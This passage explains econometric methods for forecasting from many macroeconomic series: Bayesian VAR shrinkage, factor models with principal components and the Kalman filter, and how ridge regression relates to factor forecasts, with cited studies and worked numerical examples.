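The gain can be substantial for large models. Bańbura and colleagues forecast the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate, twelve months ahead and compared their forecasts with those of a random walk with drift. Adding the prior, with τ set loosely at 10λ, cut the relative MSFE from 1.48 to 0.93 with 20 variables and from 1.93 to 0.92 with 131. With seven variables, the prior slightly improved the twelve-month forecast but worsened the forecasts one, three and six months ahead.

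A very small τ forces the VAR into a form that contains only changes in the variables, which rules out cointegration. Variables are cointegrated if each of them drifts but some combination of them does not, as when consumption stays near a stable share of income. Sims therefore used a single extra row in which all the variables equal their starting averages together and the constant is included. This row also favours forecasts of no change, but it allows long-run relationships between variables. In his model, the sum-of-coefficients rows added little or nothing once this row was included.

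Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012), in *Bayesian VARs*, used both kinds of row in an 18-variable monthly model of the United States and found that models in levels benefit a lot from having both. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, went further, using economic theory to decide which combinations of variables should be stable in the long run and which should drift.

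### Choosing the tightness

Litterman chose λ by trying several values on past data. His 1979 system had seven quarterly variables with six lags, or 43 coefficients per equation. He forecast one to eight quarters ahead from 1971 to 1975 and divided each root mean squared error by that of a forecast of no change. These are the averages over the eight horizons:

| Variable | Least squares | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
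|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP growth | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Commercial paper rate | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

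Least squares did worse than a forecast of no change for five of the seven variables. With shrinkage, only the investment forecast was still worse. Litterman settled on a prior tightness of 0.2, but accuracy varied little between 0.5 and 0.1 compared with the gain from shrinking at all.

A λ of 0.2 may not suit larger models. In the simplified example, it gives the data a weight of 0.80 on every first lag, which is risky when each equation has 131 of them. Bańbura and colleagues argued that λ should fall as the number of variables rises, and they set it by matching in-sample fit. They first estimated a three-variable VAR by least squares on data from the 1960s and measured how well it fitted employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate relative to a random walk. For each larger model, they then picked the λ that gave the same average fit for those three variables, so that adding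 variables would not by itself improve the fit.

This rule is easy to apply, but its target is somewhat arbitrary. The three-variable VAR had 13 lags, so each equation had 40 coefficients estimated on ten years of data, and some of its fit was overfitting. The rule also applies no shrinkage to the three-variable model, which puts that model at a disadvantage in any comparison with the larger models.

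A more principled method is to choose the λ that maximizes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data for a given λ, averaged over the coefficient values that the prior allows. The marginal likelihood also equals the product of the densities of each period's data given the earlier periods, so it measures one-step-ahead forecasting performance within the sample. A λ that lets the coefficients fit noise leads to poor forecasts of the next observation and therefore a low marginal likelihood.

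In the simplified example, if the true coefficients differ from their prior means with variance λ², the least-squares estimates differ from those means with variance λ² + 0.01, where 0.01 is the variance of the sampling error. If the root-mean-square difference between the estimates and the prior means, over many coefficients, is 0.15, the marginal likelihood is highest at λ² = 0.15² − 0.01, which makes λ about 0.11. If the difference is only 0.106, the best λ is about 0.035. If it is 0.10 or less, sampling error could account for all of it, and the best λ is zero.

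Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, developed this method for VARs. They treated λ and the other tightness numbers as unknown parameters with their own priors, so the data help choose them. When the error variances are constant and ϑ = 1, a formula gives the marginal likelihood directly, so the search over λ is fast even for large models.

Whether optimizing λ improves the forecasts depends on how good the default was. In Carriero and colleagues' 18-variable model, optimizing λ never made the forecasts worse, but the average gain was small. Optimizing the number of lags also generally helped.

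### Litterman's forecasting record

In a 1984 paper, Doan, Litterman and Sims reported the first large test of shrinkage outside Litterman's own seven-variable system. They applied the method to ten monthly variables, and their out-of-sample forecasts were better than those from separate equations using only each variable's own past. Their prior damped the effects of one variable on another, but the estimates still showed considerable interaction.

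By then Litterman had been publishing a forecast every month since May 1980, using a quarterly model with six variables: real gross national product (GNP), the GNP deflator (a broad price index), business investment, the Treasury bill rate, unemployment and the money supply. He did not adjust the results using his own judgement. In his first forecast, he predicted that unemployment would rise from 6.1 per cent to above 11 per cent by the end of 1982, while three well-known commercial forecasters, Chase, DRI and Wharton, expected a peak between 7.5 and 8.2 per cent. Unemployment peaked at 10.8 per cent in late 1982.

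After five years he compared the records. The table gives root mean squared errors, in per cent for GNP and the deflator and in percentage points for unemployment. A forecast labelled one quarter ahead is for the current quarter.

| Variable | Quarters ahead | Litterman | Chase | DRI | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | 4 | 1.83 | 2.69 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
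| | 8 | 2.96 | 3.58 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| GNP deflator | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| | 4 | 2.97 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| | 8 | 8.03 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.31 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| | 4 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| | 8 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.67 |

The VAR was clearly better for output a year ahead and somewhat better for unemployment, but its errors for the price level were about twice as large as its competitors'. These forecasts were published before the outcomes were known, so they are better evidence than a simulated test. However, they cover only one deep recession and recovery, and forecasts made a month apart share most of their errors. Litterman used simulations to estimate the sampling error. By his estimates, the VAR's inflation forecasts were more than two standard errors worse than the best competitor's at every horizon. Its advantage on output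 was between one and two standard errors at horizons of four to seven quarters.

Litterman also counted how often each forecaster came closest to the outcome. The VAR was closest in 34.8 per cent of 1,604 cases, ahead of DRI at 27.3 per cent. This count makes the VAR look better than it was, because the three commercial forecasts were usually close together and split the wins among themselves.

The inflation result is a reason to be cautious about tests on past data. In a simulated test for 1976–79, an earlier version of the VAR forecast inflation better than the other methods Litterman compared, at every horizon, but its inflation forecasts were the worst over the next five years. According to Sims, who took over the forecasts in 1986, the model kept predicting that inflation would return to its long-run average, even after many quarters of errors in the same direction.

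Litterman tried to solve the problem by adding series. He found that including the value of the dollar and stock prices would have reduced the one-year-ahead error for the deflator by 32 per cent over the previous nine years, and he later added commodity prices. In his tests, changes that improved the inflation forecasts tended to worsen those for output and employment. He had picked the new series to limit this, but Sims judged that he had not entirely succeeded. Sims kept the nine variables but let the coefficients drift more over time and let the error variances change. In simulated forecasts, this made the price forecasts much more accurate and the interest rate forecasts slightly less accurate, with little change for the other variables.

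Litterman also built a 40-variable model for policy analysis, but Bańbura and colleagues report that he supplemented shrinkage by excluding most variables from each equation, leaving about ten. Sims had wanted to avoid such restrictions. Bańbura and colleagues concluded that the exclusions were unnecessary, provided that λ falls as variables are added.

### Changing volatility and the cost of computing it

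The fast version of the method assumes that error variances stay constant throughout the sample. Economies have calm and turbulent periods, so many newer VARs include stochastic volatility, in which the logarithm of each error variance follows its own random walk. This changes the estimated coefficients as well as the width of the forecast intervals, because turbulent periods get less weight in the estimation. If the standard deviation of the error in one month is four times its usual size, that month gets a sixteenth of the weight of a normal month.

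With stochastic volatility, no formula gives the posterior, so economists simulate it, usually by Gibbs sampling. The computer draws random values for one block of unknowns, such as the coefficients, given the current values of the others, then moves to the next block and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Changing variances also mean the equations weight the same months differently, so they can no longer share one matrix inversion. A prior with ϑ below 1 also prevents them from sharing one.

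Drawing all the coefficients together takes on the order of (n²p)³ operations per draw, according to *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2025). Inverting the shared matrix takes about (np)³, which is fewer by a factor of n³. That factor is 8,000 for 20 variables and more than two million for 131, and the larger computation is repeated in every draw.

In 2019, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino reduced the computation by drawing the coefficients one equation at a time. This replaces the inversion of one matrix with n²p rows by the inversion of n matrices with about np rows each, which cuts the work by a factor of n², or 400 for 20 variables and about 17,000 for 131. Their original algorithm was wrong because, when it drew one equation's coefficients, it ignored the information about them in the later equations, whose errors are linked to that equation's errors.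 A 2022 corrigendum fixed this and still draws the coefficients one equation at a time.

With this approach, economists can also use priors that differ by equation, including priors that let the data help determine how strongly to shrink each coefficient. These replace λ² with λ²ψ, where each coefficient has its own ψ. Most of the ψs end up small, but a few can be very large. With λ = 0.035 and a sampling standard error of 0.10, the weight on the data is 0.92 for a coefficient with ψ = 100 and 0.01 for one with ψ = 0.1. The forecaster can therefore shrink useful predictors less than useless ones. However, these priors add one unknown for each coefficient, or 223,093 in a VAR with 131 variables and 13 lags, and short samples contain little information about any single ψ.

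Another way to save time is to approximate the posterior. Gustafsson and Villani did this for a type of VAR that many central banks use, which has a prior on each variable's long-run average. Their method, variational inference, searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It treats the coefficients, the long-run averages and the error variances as three independent blocks and adjusts each in turn until the result stops changing. A forecaster who adds a month of data can start from the previous month's solution, whereas Gibbs sampling has to start again.

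In a simulated two-variable system with 100 observations, the approximation gave almost the same point forecasts as 100,000 Gibbs draws. It understated the uncertainty about the long-run averages when the prior on them was vague, but was much more accurate with the kind of informative prior forecasters normally use. It can be orders of magnitude faster than Gibbs sampling for comparing models by their past forecasts, which requires a new estimate at every date. The model assumes constant error variances, so these results do not show how well the approximation would handle stochastic volatility.

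A forecaster who needs only a point forecast may not need simulation. Carriero and colleagues compared quick methods with full simulation in an 18-variable model with constant variances. Simulating forecasts several months ahead made their point forecasts essentially no more accurate, but it improved their estimates of the whole range of possible outcomes, especially at longer horizons. They also found no benefit from Litterman's original prior, which puts an extra penalty on other variables' lags and fixes the error variances.

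## How a factor model compresses a panel

A factor model forecasts from a few weighted averages of the series in the panel instead of shrinking the coefficients on every series, so least squares has only a few coefficients to estimate. This works if the series share much of their movement. In a recession, output, employment, orders and hours worked all fall within a few months of one another, and a forecaster who knows the common movement learns little more from the individual series.

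### The index models of 1977

Factor analysis began in psychology in 1904, when Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests by a single unobserved general ability. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, trace how economists adapted the method to data that depend on their own past. The first steps were two works of 1977, one by John Geweke and the other by Sims and Sargent (1977), *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory*. Sims and Sargent called the factors indexes. They concluded that, in a small system, two indexes could explain 80 per cent or more of the variance of major variables such as unemployment and industrial production. One index was associated mainly with the real variables and the other with prices.

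In the version most forecasters now use, series i in period t is

x_it = ℓ_i1 f_1t + … + ℓ_ir f_rt + e_it,

where f_1t to f_rt are the r factors, the ℓs are the loadings of series i, and e_it is its idiosyncratic component, the part that the factors do not explain. The factors follow a VAR of their own,

f_t = A₁f_{t−1} + … + A_p f_{t−p} + u_t,

where f_t is the list of r factors, each A is an r-by-r table of coefficients and u_t holds the shocks to the factors.

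Suppose a single factor has a variance of 1, payroll growth has a loading of 0.8 on it, and housing starts have a loading of 0.5. If both series also have a variance of 1, the factor gives them a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. In a panel of 131 series, 131 loadings can account for all 8,515 pairwise correlations this way. With three factors, the panel has 393 loadings, and a 13-lag VAR for the factors has 117 lag coefficients, compared with 223,093 in a 13-lag VAR for the series themselves.

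A factor model needs fewer parameters because it assumes that the past of one series can help predict another only through the factors. Sims had objected to restrictions that economists chose equation by equation on weak theoretical grounds. The factor restriction applies to all the series alike, and economists can test it against the data.

The data do not determine the factors uniquely. If a model has an output factor and a price factor, their sum and difference fit the data equally well once the loadings are adjusted. A label such as "the real activity factor" is therefore an interpretation. Forecasts are the same with either pair of factors, because the coefficients on the factors adjust too.

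### Strict and approximate factor models

Geweke, Sargent and Sims assumed that the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated with one another. Economists call a model with this assumption a strict, or exact, factor model. With a handful of series, the assumption is necessary to distinguish a movement common to all the series from one that only a few share.

In a detailed panel, the assumption that series are related only through the common factors is false. For example, FRED-MD's separate series for different lengths of unemployment share more than the state of the economy. In *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2003) found that 115 of 147 US series had an idiosyncratic correlation above 0.5 with at least one other series.

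An approximate factor model, which Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild introduced in 1983 for asset prices, allows some correlation between idiosyncratic components. The model limits this correlation through the largest eigenvalue of the components' covariance matrix, which is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the components can have if the squared weights add up to 1. As the number of series grows, this eigenvalue stays below a fixed limit, while the r eigenvalues that belong to the factors grow without limit.

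A simple average shows why this is enough. Suppose that every series equals one factor plus an idiosyncratic component with a variance of 1. The average of N series is then the factor plus the average idiosyncratic component, and the variance of that second part is the error in the estimated factor:

| Correlation between idiosyncratic components | 100 series | 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.001 |
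| 0.5 within groups of five, none between groups | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 between every pair | 0.505 | 0.5005 |

Correlation within small groups triples the error, but the error still goes to zero as the panel grows. If all the components are correlated, the error never falls below 0.5, because what they share is another factor.

With six series, a longer history improves the estimated loadings, but the estimate of the factor for March 1990 still contains the noise in that month's six observations. Only more series can average out that noise. Barigozzi and Hallin call this benefit of adding series the "blessing of dimensionality". The theory allows more series than months, a case in which least squares breaks down. But it assumes that the added series satisfy the conditions on correlation, and real ones may not.

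### The diffusion index forecast

Stock and Watson popularized forecasting with factors from large panels in two papers of 2002, and called the result a diffusion index forecast. They estimated the factors by principal components. Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, write this as a least-squares problem: choose the factors and loadings together so that the sum of all the squared idiosyncratic components, over every series and every period, is as small as possible. The whole procedure has six steps:

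1. Transform each series to make it stationary, for example with the FRED-MD codes.
2. Standardize each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the series with the largest variances would dominate the factors.
3. Compute the correlation matrix of the N series and its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector contains the weights of the first principal component, the weighted sum with the largest variance. The second component has the largest variance among weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
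4. Choose the number of components, r.
5. Use least squares to estimate the equation y_{t+h} = c + β₁f̂_1t + … + β_r f̂_rt + γ₁y_t + … + γ_q y_{t−q+1} + ε_{t+h}, where y is the target and the f̂s are the components.
6. Insert the latest values of the components and the target to get the forecast h months ahead.

The regression predicts the target h months ahead directly, so it needs no VAR for the factors. It includes the target's own past values to pick up movements that the factors miss. In a test on past data, the forecaster has to repeat all six steps at every date, because estimating the factors once on the full sample would let later data into earlier forecasts.

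An invented panel of four standardized series illustrates the steps. The target is consumer spending growth one month ahead, in per cent, and the example does not use past spending as a predictor.

| Month | Output | Employment | Sales | Prices | Average of output, employment and sales | Spending growth, next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
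| 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 6 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1 | −1.4 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 8 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.6 | 1 |

Each pair among output, employment and sales has a correlation of 0.64, and none of the three is correlated with prices. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.28, 1, 0.36 and 0.36. They add up to 4, the number of series, so the first component accounts for 57 per cent of the panel's variance. This component is proportional to the average of output, employment and sales, and gives no weight to prices. The second component is the price series alone.

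Regressing next month's spending growth on the average of output, employment and sales gives a forecast of 2 + 1.05 × average. If output is 0.2 and employment and sales are both 1.4 in month 9, the average is 1 and the forecast for spending growth in month 10 is 3.05 per cent.

The regression on the average has a mean squared error of 0.16 over the eight months, compared with 0.36 for a regression on any one of the three activity series. The data were generated from a factor equal to 1 in the first four months and −1 in the last four. Each activity series is 0.8 times this factor plus noise, and spending depends on the factor alone. The average does better because averaging cancels some of the noise. Least squares on all three activity series would give exactly the same fit here, but it would need three slope coefficients instead of one, and with a hundred such series it would need a hundred.

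The remaining error of 0.16 comes entirely from estimating the factor. In *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, Djogbenou (2026) splits the forecast error of this kind of regression into three parts: the unpredictable shock, the error in the regression coefficients, and the error in the estimated factors. An ordinary autoregression has only the first two.

### Adding factors to a VAR

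Factors can also go into a VAR. In 2005, Ben Bernanke, Jean Boivin and Piotr Eliasz proposed the factor-augmented VAR, or FAVAR, to measure the effects of monetary policy. The economist estimates a few factors from a large panel and puts them in a small VAR with variables of direct interest, such as the federal funds rate. A FAVAR with three factors, the funds rate and 13 lags has 52 lag coefficients per equation, or 208 in total.

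A diffusion index forecast needs a separate regression for each target and horizon. A FAVAR forecasts its variables at all horizons by feeding each forecast into the next, and the loadings then turn the factor forecasts into forecasts for any series in the panel. However, an error in the VAR's equations carries over from one month to the next. For policy work, the same loadings show how a change in the funds rate affects each of the hundred or more series, while a VAR with six variables shows the effect only on those six.

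### Factors that act with a delay

Ordinary principal components use only the correlations between series in the same month. Suppose an unpredictable shock moves orders this month and employment next month. Orders and employment are then uncorrelated within a month, although orders predict next month's employment exactly, apart from noise. In a large panel of such series, principal components would give two factors, one for the series that react at once and one for those that react a month later, even though there is only one shock.

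A model with dynamic loadings lets each series respond to present and past shocks with its own pattern of delays. If there are q shocks and the responses last s months beyond the first, an ordinary factor model can reproduce these responses with q(s + 1) factors, so two shocks whose responses last two months beyond the first require six. If the responses fade gradually and at a different speed in each series, no finite number of ordinary factors reproduces them exactly.

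Geweke, Sargent and Sims had used dynamic loadings, but only in strict factor models. In 2000 Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin combined dynamic loadings with weakly correlated idiosyncratic components. Their method, dynamic principal components, starts from the correlations between series at all leads and lags. It breaks these down by cycle length and extracts principal components at each length. The components are weighted sums of past, present and future values of the series.

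The future values are a serious problem for forecasting because they don't exist for the last month of the sample, which the forecaster needs most. For this reason, Barigozzi and Hallin (2024), in *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak*, consider the original method unsuitable for forecasting. Forni and his co-authors later developed versions that use only present and past values, and reported in 2018 that these forecast better than Stock and Watson's method.

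Another advantage of the dynamic approach is that it splits a series into common and idiosyncratic components that are uncorrelated at every lead and lag, so a forecaster can predict each from its own past and add the two forecasts. In the ordinary model, the components may be uncorrelated only within the same month, and last month's idiosyncratic component can still help predict this month's common one. Barigozzi and Hallin conclude that the dynamic model is better overall, though Hallin helped invent it and they concede that the ordinary model remains much more popular.

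### Missing data and the Kalman filter

Basic principal components needs a complete panel, so it handles the ragged edge of the latest data poorly. State-space estimation avoids this problem by using both the factor model's equation linking the series to the factors and its VAR for the factors. Its main tool, the Kalman filter, goes through the sample one month at a time, predicting each month's factors from the previous month's and then correcting the prediction with whatever series are available.

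Suppose a single factor follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8 and a shock variance of 0.5. If last month's factor is known to be 1, the prediction for this month is 0.8, with an error variance of 0.5. Payrolls are released first, with a standardized value of 0.2. Their loading is 1 and their idiosyncratic variance is also 0.5, so the prediction and the payroll figure are equally reliable, and the new estimate is their average, 0.5. Industrial production then comes out at −0.1, with the same loading and variance, and the estimate becomes the average of all three numbers, 0.3. If industrial production had an idiosyncratic variance of 2, it would get a quarter of the weight of payrolls.

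The filter needs to know the loadings, the factor VAR and the variances. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates them by alternating between two steps:

1. Given the current parameter values, estimate the factors in every month with the Kalman smoother, which also uses later data to improve earlier estimates.
2. Given these estimates and their uncertainty, update the loadings, the VAR coefficients and the variances by regression.

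Principal components can provide the starting values, and the algorithm then repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. The calculation skips missing observations, wherever they are in the panel.

Unlike principal components, this method uses the persistence of the factors and gives noisy series less weight, but the forecaster has to specify how the factors evolve. The usual version also treats the idiosyncratic components as uncorrelated. This is wrong for most panels, but the resulting error vanishes as the number of series and periods grows. Barigozzi and Trapin (2025), in *Quasi maximum likelihood estimation of high-dimensional approximate dynamic matrix factor models*, prove a similar result for data that form a table in every period, such as the same indicators for several countries. State-space methods are now among the most common factor methods in policy institutions, especially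 for nowcasting.

### How many factors

Every extra component improves the fit to the panel, just as an extra regressor improves the fit of an equation. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed criteria in 2002 that charge a penalty for each one. A common version picks the r that minimizes

ln V(r) + r × [(N + T)/(NT)] × ln(min(N, T)),

where V(r) is the average squared idiosyncratic component after extracting r factors, and min(N, T) is the smaller of the number of series and the number of periods. With 126 series and 300 months, the penalty is 0.0545 per factor. Another factor is therefore worth including if it reduces the unexplained variance by more than about 5.3 per cent. The penalty shrinks as N and T grow, but slowly enough to keep out components that only fit noise.

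In simulations, Bai and Ng could determine the number of factors quite precisely with as few as 40 series, as long as the idiosyncratic components were independent. Barigozzi and Hallin note that in real panels the popular methods often find too many factors, because some factors affect only part of the panel and because idiosyncratic components are correlated. Other methods rely on a gap in the eigenvalues, for example by choosing the r that maximizes the ratio of the rth eigenvalue to the next, but in practice there is often no clear gap.

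The number of factors that best summarizes the panel can still be wrong for a particular forecast, because principal components are computed without using the target. In the four-series example, the second component is useless for predicting spending. If the target were next month's inflation, it might be the only useful component, although it accounts for a quarter of the panel's variance. Boivin and Ng point out that a factor that dominates a small panel can rank much lower in a larger one, so a forecaster who keeps only the first few components will lose it.

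Groen and Kapetanios raise a more basic objection to the assumption, made in most theory, that the target depends on the panel only through the factors. If the target is itself an economic series with an idiosyncratic component, closely related series may help predict that component, which common factors cannot capture. When a few series matter directly in this way, a regression on principal components cannot produce the best possible forecast, however large the panel. Groen and Kapetanios suggest partial least squares, which chooses components that have the highest possible covariance with the target.

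A forecaster can also choose the number of factors, r, by comparing how well different values have forecast the target variable in the past. This is more directly tied to forecasting the target than a criterion based on the panel, but it uses only one series' history and can overfit.

### Why shrinkage and factors give similar forecasts

Shrinkage and principal components seem to be opposites, since one keeps all the series and the other replaces them. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, showed that they are close relatives. The kind of shrinkage they studied is ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients β to minimize

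(sum of squared errors) + ν × (sum of squared βs).

This is equivalent to giving every coefficient a prior mean of 0 and the same prior variance. If the error variance is 1 and the prior standard deviation is λ, then ν = 1/λ².

Any regression on N series can be rewritten as a regression on their N principal components. Least squares uses each component's estimated coefficient in full. Ridge multiplies it by d/(d + ν), where d is the component's eigenvalue, here measured as its sum of squares over the sample. This is the same weight on the data as in the earlier shrinkage example, with a component in place of a single regressor. Principal-components regression multiplies the coefficient by 1 for the first r components and by 0 for the rest. With ν = 10 and r = 2, the weights are:

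| Eigenvalue d | Least squares | Ridge | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The two methods differ mostly in how they treat components with medium-sized eigenvalues. Macroeconomic panels have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so the forecasts are usually similar. Both methods fail when the target depends on a component with a small eigenvalue.

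The formula also shows why λ should fall as series are added. Suppose the panel becomes ten times as large, with the same factors behind it. In an idealized case, the factors' eigenvalues grow to 1,000 and 200, while the small eigenvalues stay near 1 but become far more numerous. If ν stays at 10, each small component keeps its weight of 0.09, and together they add more estimation error. If ν rises to 100, the factors keep their weights of 0.91 and 0.67, and the weight on each small component falls to 0.01.

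If ν is proportional to the number of series, N, λ is proportional to 1/√N. Going from 20 series to 131 would then reduce λ from 0.108 to 0.042, not far from the 0.035 that Bańbura and colleagues chose.

De Mol and colleagues proved that, under an approximate factor structure, the ridge forecast converges to the best forecast possible with known factors if the penalty ν grows in proportion to the number of series and, as the sample length T increases, at a rate between √T and T. The number of series can exceed the number of months by any margin. The proof requires factors that run through the whole panel, so it does not cover adding series unrelated to them. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower than for principal components, but the result allows more correlation between idiosyncratic components.

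They then compared the methods on 131 monthly US series, forecasting industrial production and consumer price inflation twelve months ahead. They estimated each model on the latest ten years of data, without lags of the predictors. They also tried the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients instead of their squares and so sets many to exactly zero. The table shows each method's MSFE relative to a random walk with drift, using a setting that gave the method its lowest error over the full period.

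| Target | Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 10 principal components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
| | Ridge, ν = 292 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| | Lasso, 10 series | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| Inflation | 3 principal components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| | Ridge, ν = 528 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| | Lasso, 10 series | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 |

Nobody could have known these settings in advance, so the errors somewhat overstate the accuracy of all three methods. The exact choice made little difference for ridge, whose relative MSFE stayed between 0.56 and 0.66 for both targets with ν anywhere from about one to nine times the number of series. The number of components mattered more. Ten components were best for production but gave a relative MSFE of 0.69 for inflation, compared with 0.55 for three components. With 75 components, the forecasts of both targets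 were far worse than those of the random walk.

The ridge forecasts in the table had correlations of 0.93 and 0.92 with forecasts from ten principal components. With very weak or very strong shrinkage, the correlation fell and the errors rose, as one would expect if both methods are accurate because they capture the same common movements. The ridge forecasts of production were much smoother than the ten-component forecasts, with a variance 0.39 times that of production, compared with 0.97 times for ten components.

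The lasso's results are more surprising, since it used only ten series at a time. De Mol and colleagues attribute them to the strong correlations in the panel, which let a few well-chosen series stand in for the factors. However, the lasso chose different series at the start and the end of the test.

After 1985, none of the forecasts in the table beat the random walk. Ridge with heavier shrinkage still narrowly beat it for inflation, with a relative MSFE of 0.95 at best. Because the three methods treat the panel so differently, it is more plausible that the panel's common movements had become less useful for predicting these two targets than that each method failed for a separate reason.

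## When another series improves or worsens an estimated factor

A factor forecast can go wrong because the panel's common movements are only weakly related to the target, or because the forecaster has measured them badly. Adding series should improve the measurement, since averaging over more series cancels more noise, but this depends on which series are added. In a test on US data, Boivin and Ng found that factors from 33 selected series often forecast about as well as factors from all 147.

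### How precision grows with the panel

If a single factor drives every series with a loading of 1, and the idiosyncratic errors are independent with the same variance σ², principal components amount to a simple average of the series. The sum of N errors has a variance of Nσ², and averaging divides that variance by N², so the estimated factor has an error variance of σ²/N.

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, worked out what this error does to a forecast. The variance of the forecast error is approximately

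σ_ε² + A/T + B/N.

The terms are, in order, the unpredictable shock, the error in the regression coefficients and the error in the estimated factors. More series do not add coefficients to the regression, so they only reduce the last term, as long as they meet the theory's conditions.

The table gives an example with 300 months of data. The regression has a constant and one factor with a coefficient of 1, and both σ_ε² and the error variance of each series are 1.

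| Series (N) | From the coefficients | From the factor | Forecast error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 1.107 |
| 25 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 1.047 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 1.027 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 1.017 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 1.012 |

Going from 10 series to 25 lowers the forecast error variance by more than 5 per cent, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by 0.5 per cent. Beyond 150 series, error in the coefficients adds more to the forecast error than error in the factor does, and only a longer history can reduce the coefficient error. Most of the benefit of a large panel therefore comes from the first few dozen series, even under ideal conditions.

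### Errors that move together

Now suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum then includes N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and the variance of the estimated factor becomes

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, going from 25 series to 100 lowers the variance only from 0.136 to 0.109. With independent errors, it would fall from 0.04 to 0.01. The hundred correlated series give about the same variance as nine independent ones, and adding more correlated series could never reduce the variance below that of ten independent ones.

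Boivin and Ng extracted six factors from a panel of 147 US series and found that the remaining errors had an average absolute correlation of about 0.1. This is less damaging than the formula suggests, because the average ignores signs, and positive and negative correlations partly cancel when the forecaster combines the series. Chance also accounts for some of the correlation, since 27 years of monthly data would give an average of about 0.04 even if the errors were truly uncorrelated and had no persistence.

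The strong correlations are mostly between series that measure nearly the same thing. Two versions of the stock market index had errors with a correlation of 0.99, and so did two measures of new orders for durable goods. In the extreme case, a forecaster enters every series twice, and the variance stays at σ²/N, where N is the number of different series.

Uneven duplication does make the factor estimate less accurate. Suppose a panel has 20 independent series with an error variance of 1, and the forecaster adds four more copies of five of them. The panel now has 40 series, and each of those five original series has five times the weight of each of the others. The error variance of a simple average rises from 0.05 to 0.0875. Principal components do slightly worse, with a variance of 0.092 even if the forecaster knows the true correlations, because they treat part of the noise that the copies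 share as common movement.

### Noisy series and their weights

A series with independent errors can also worsen a simple average if it is noisy enough. If 20 new series with an error variance of 9 are added to the same 20 series with an error variance of 1, the error variance of the average rises from 0.05 to (20 × 1 + 20 × 9)/40², or 0.125. Adding just one series to a simple average helps only if the new series has an error variance less than about twice that of the others.

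The noisy series still contain information. If the forecaster weights each series by its precision (one divided by its error variance), the combined variance is 1/(20 + 20/9), or 0.045, which is lower than the 0.05 from the original 20 series alone. The harm in this case comes from giving precise and noisy series equal weight.

Principal components come close to the ideal weights here. Standardizing divides the noisy series by a larger standard deviation, and the first component also gives them smaller weights because they are less correlated with the rest. In the original units, each noisy series gets about a fifth of the weight of a clean one, while the ideal is a ninth. If the forecaster knows the true correlations, the variance is 0.048. Principal components thus handle independent noise much better than near-duplicates, although estimating the correlations from a short sample adds some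 error in both cases.

Ideal weights for correlated errors would require the errors' whole covariance matrix, which has 10,878 distinct entries for 147 series. Boivin and Ng point out that the forecaster can't use the estimated matrix because it has no inverse. Removing k factors from N series leaves residuals whose covariance matrix has rank N − k. Boivin and Ng instead used cruder weights based on each series' own error variance, or on its average covariance with the others.

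### Boivin and Ng's simulations

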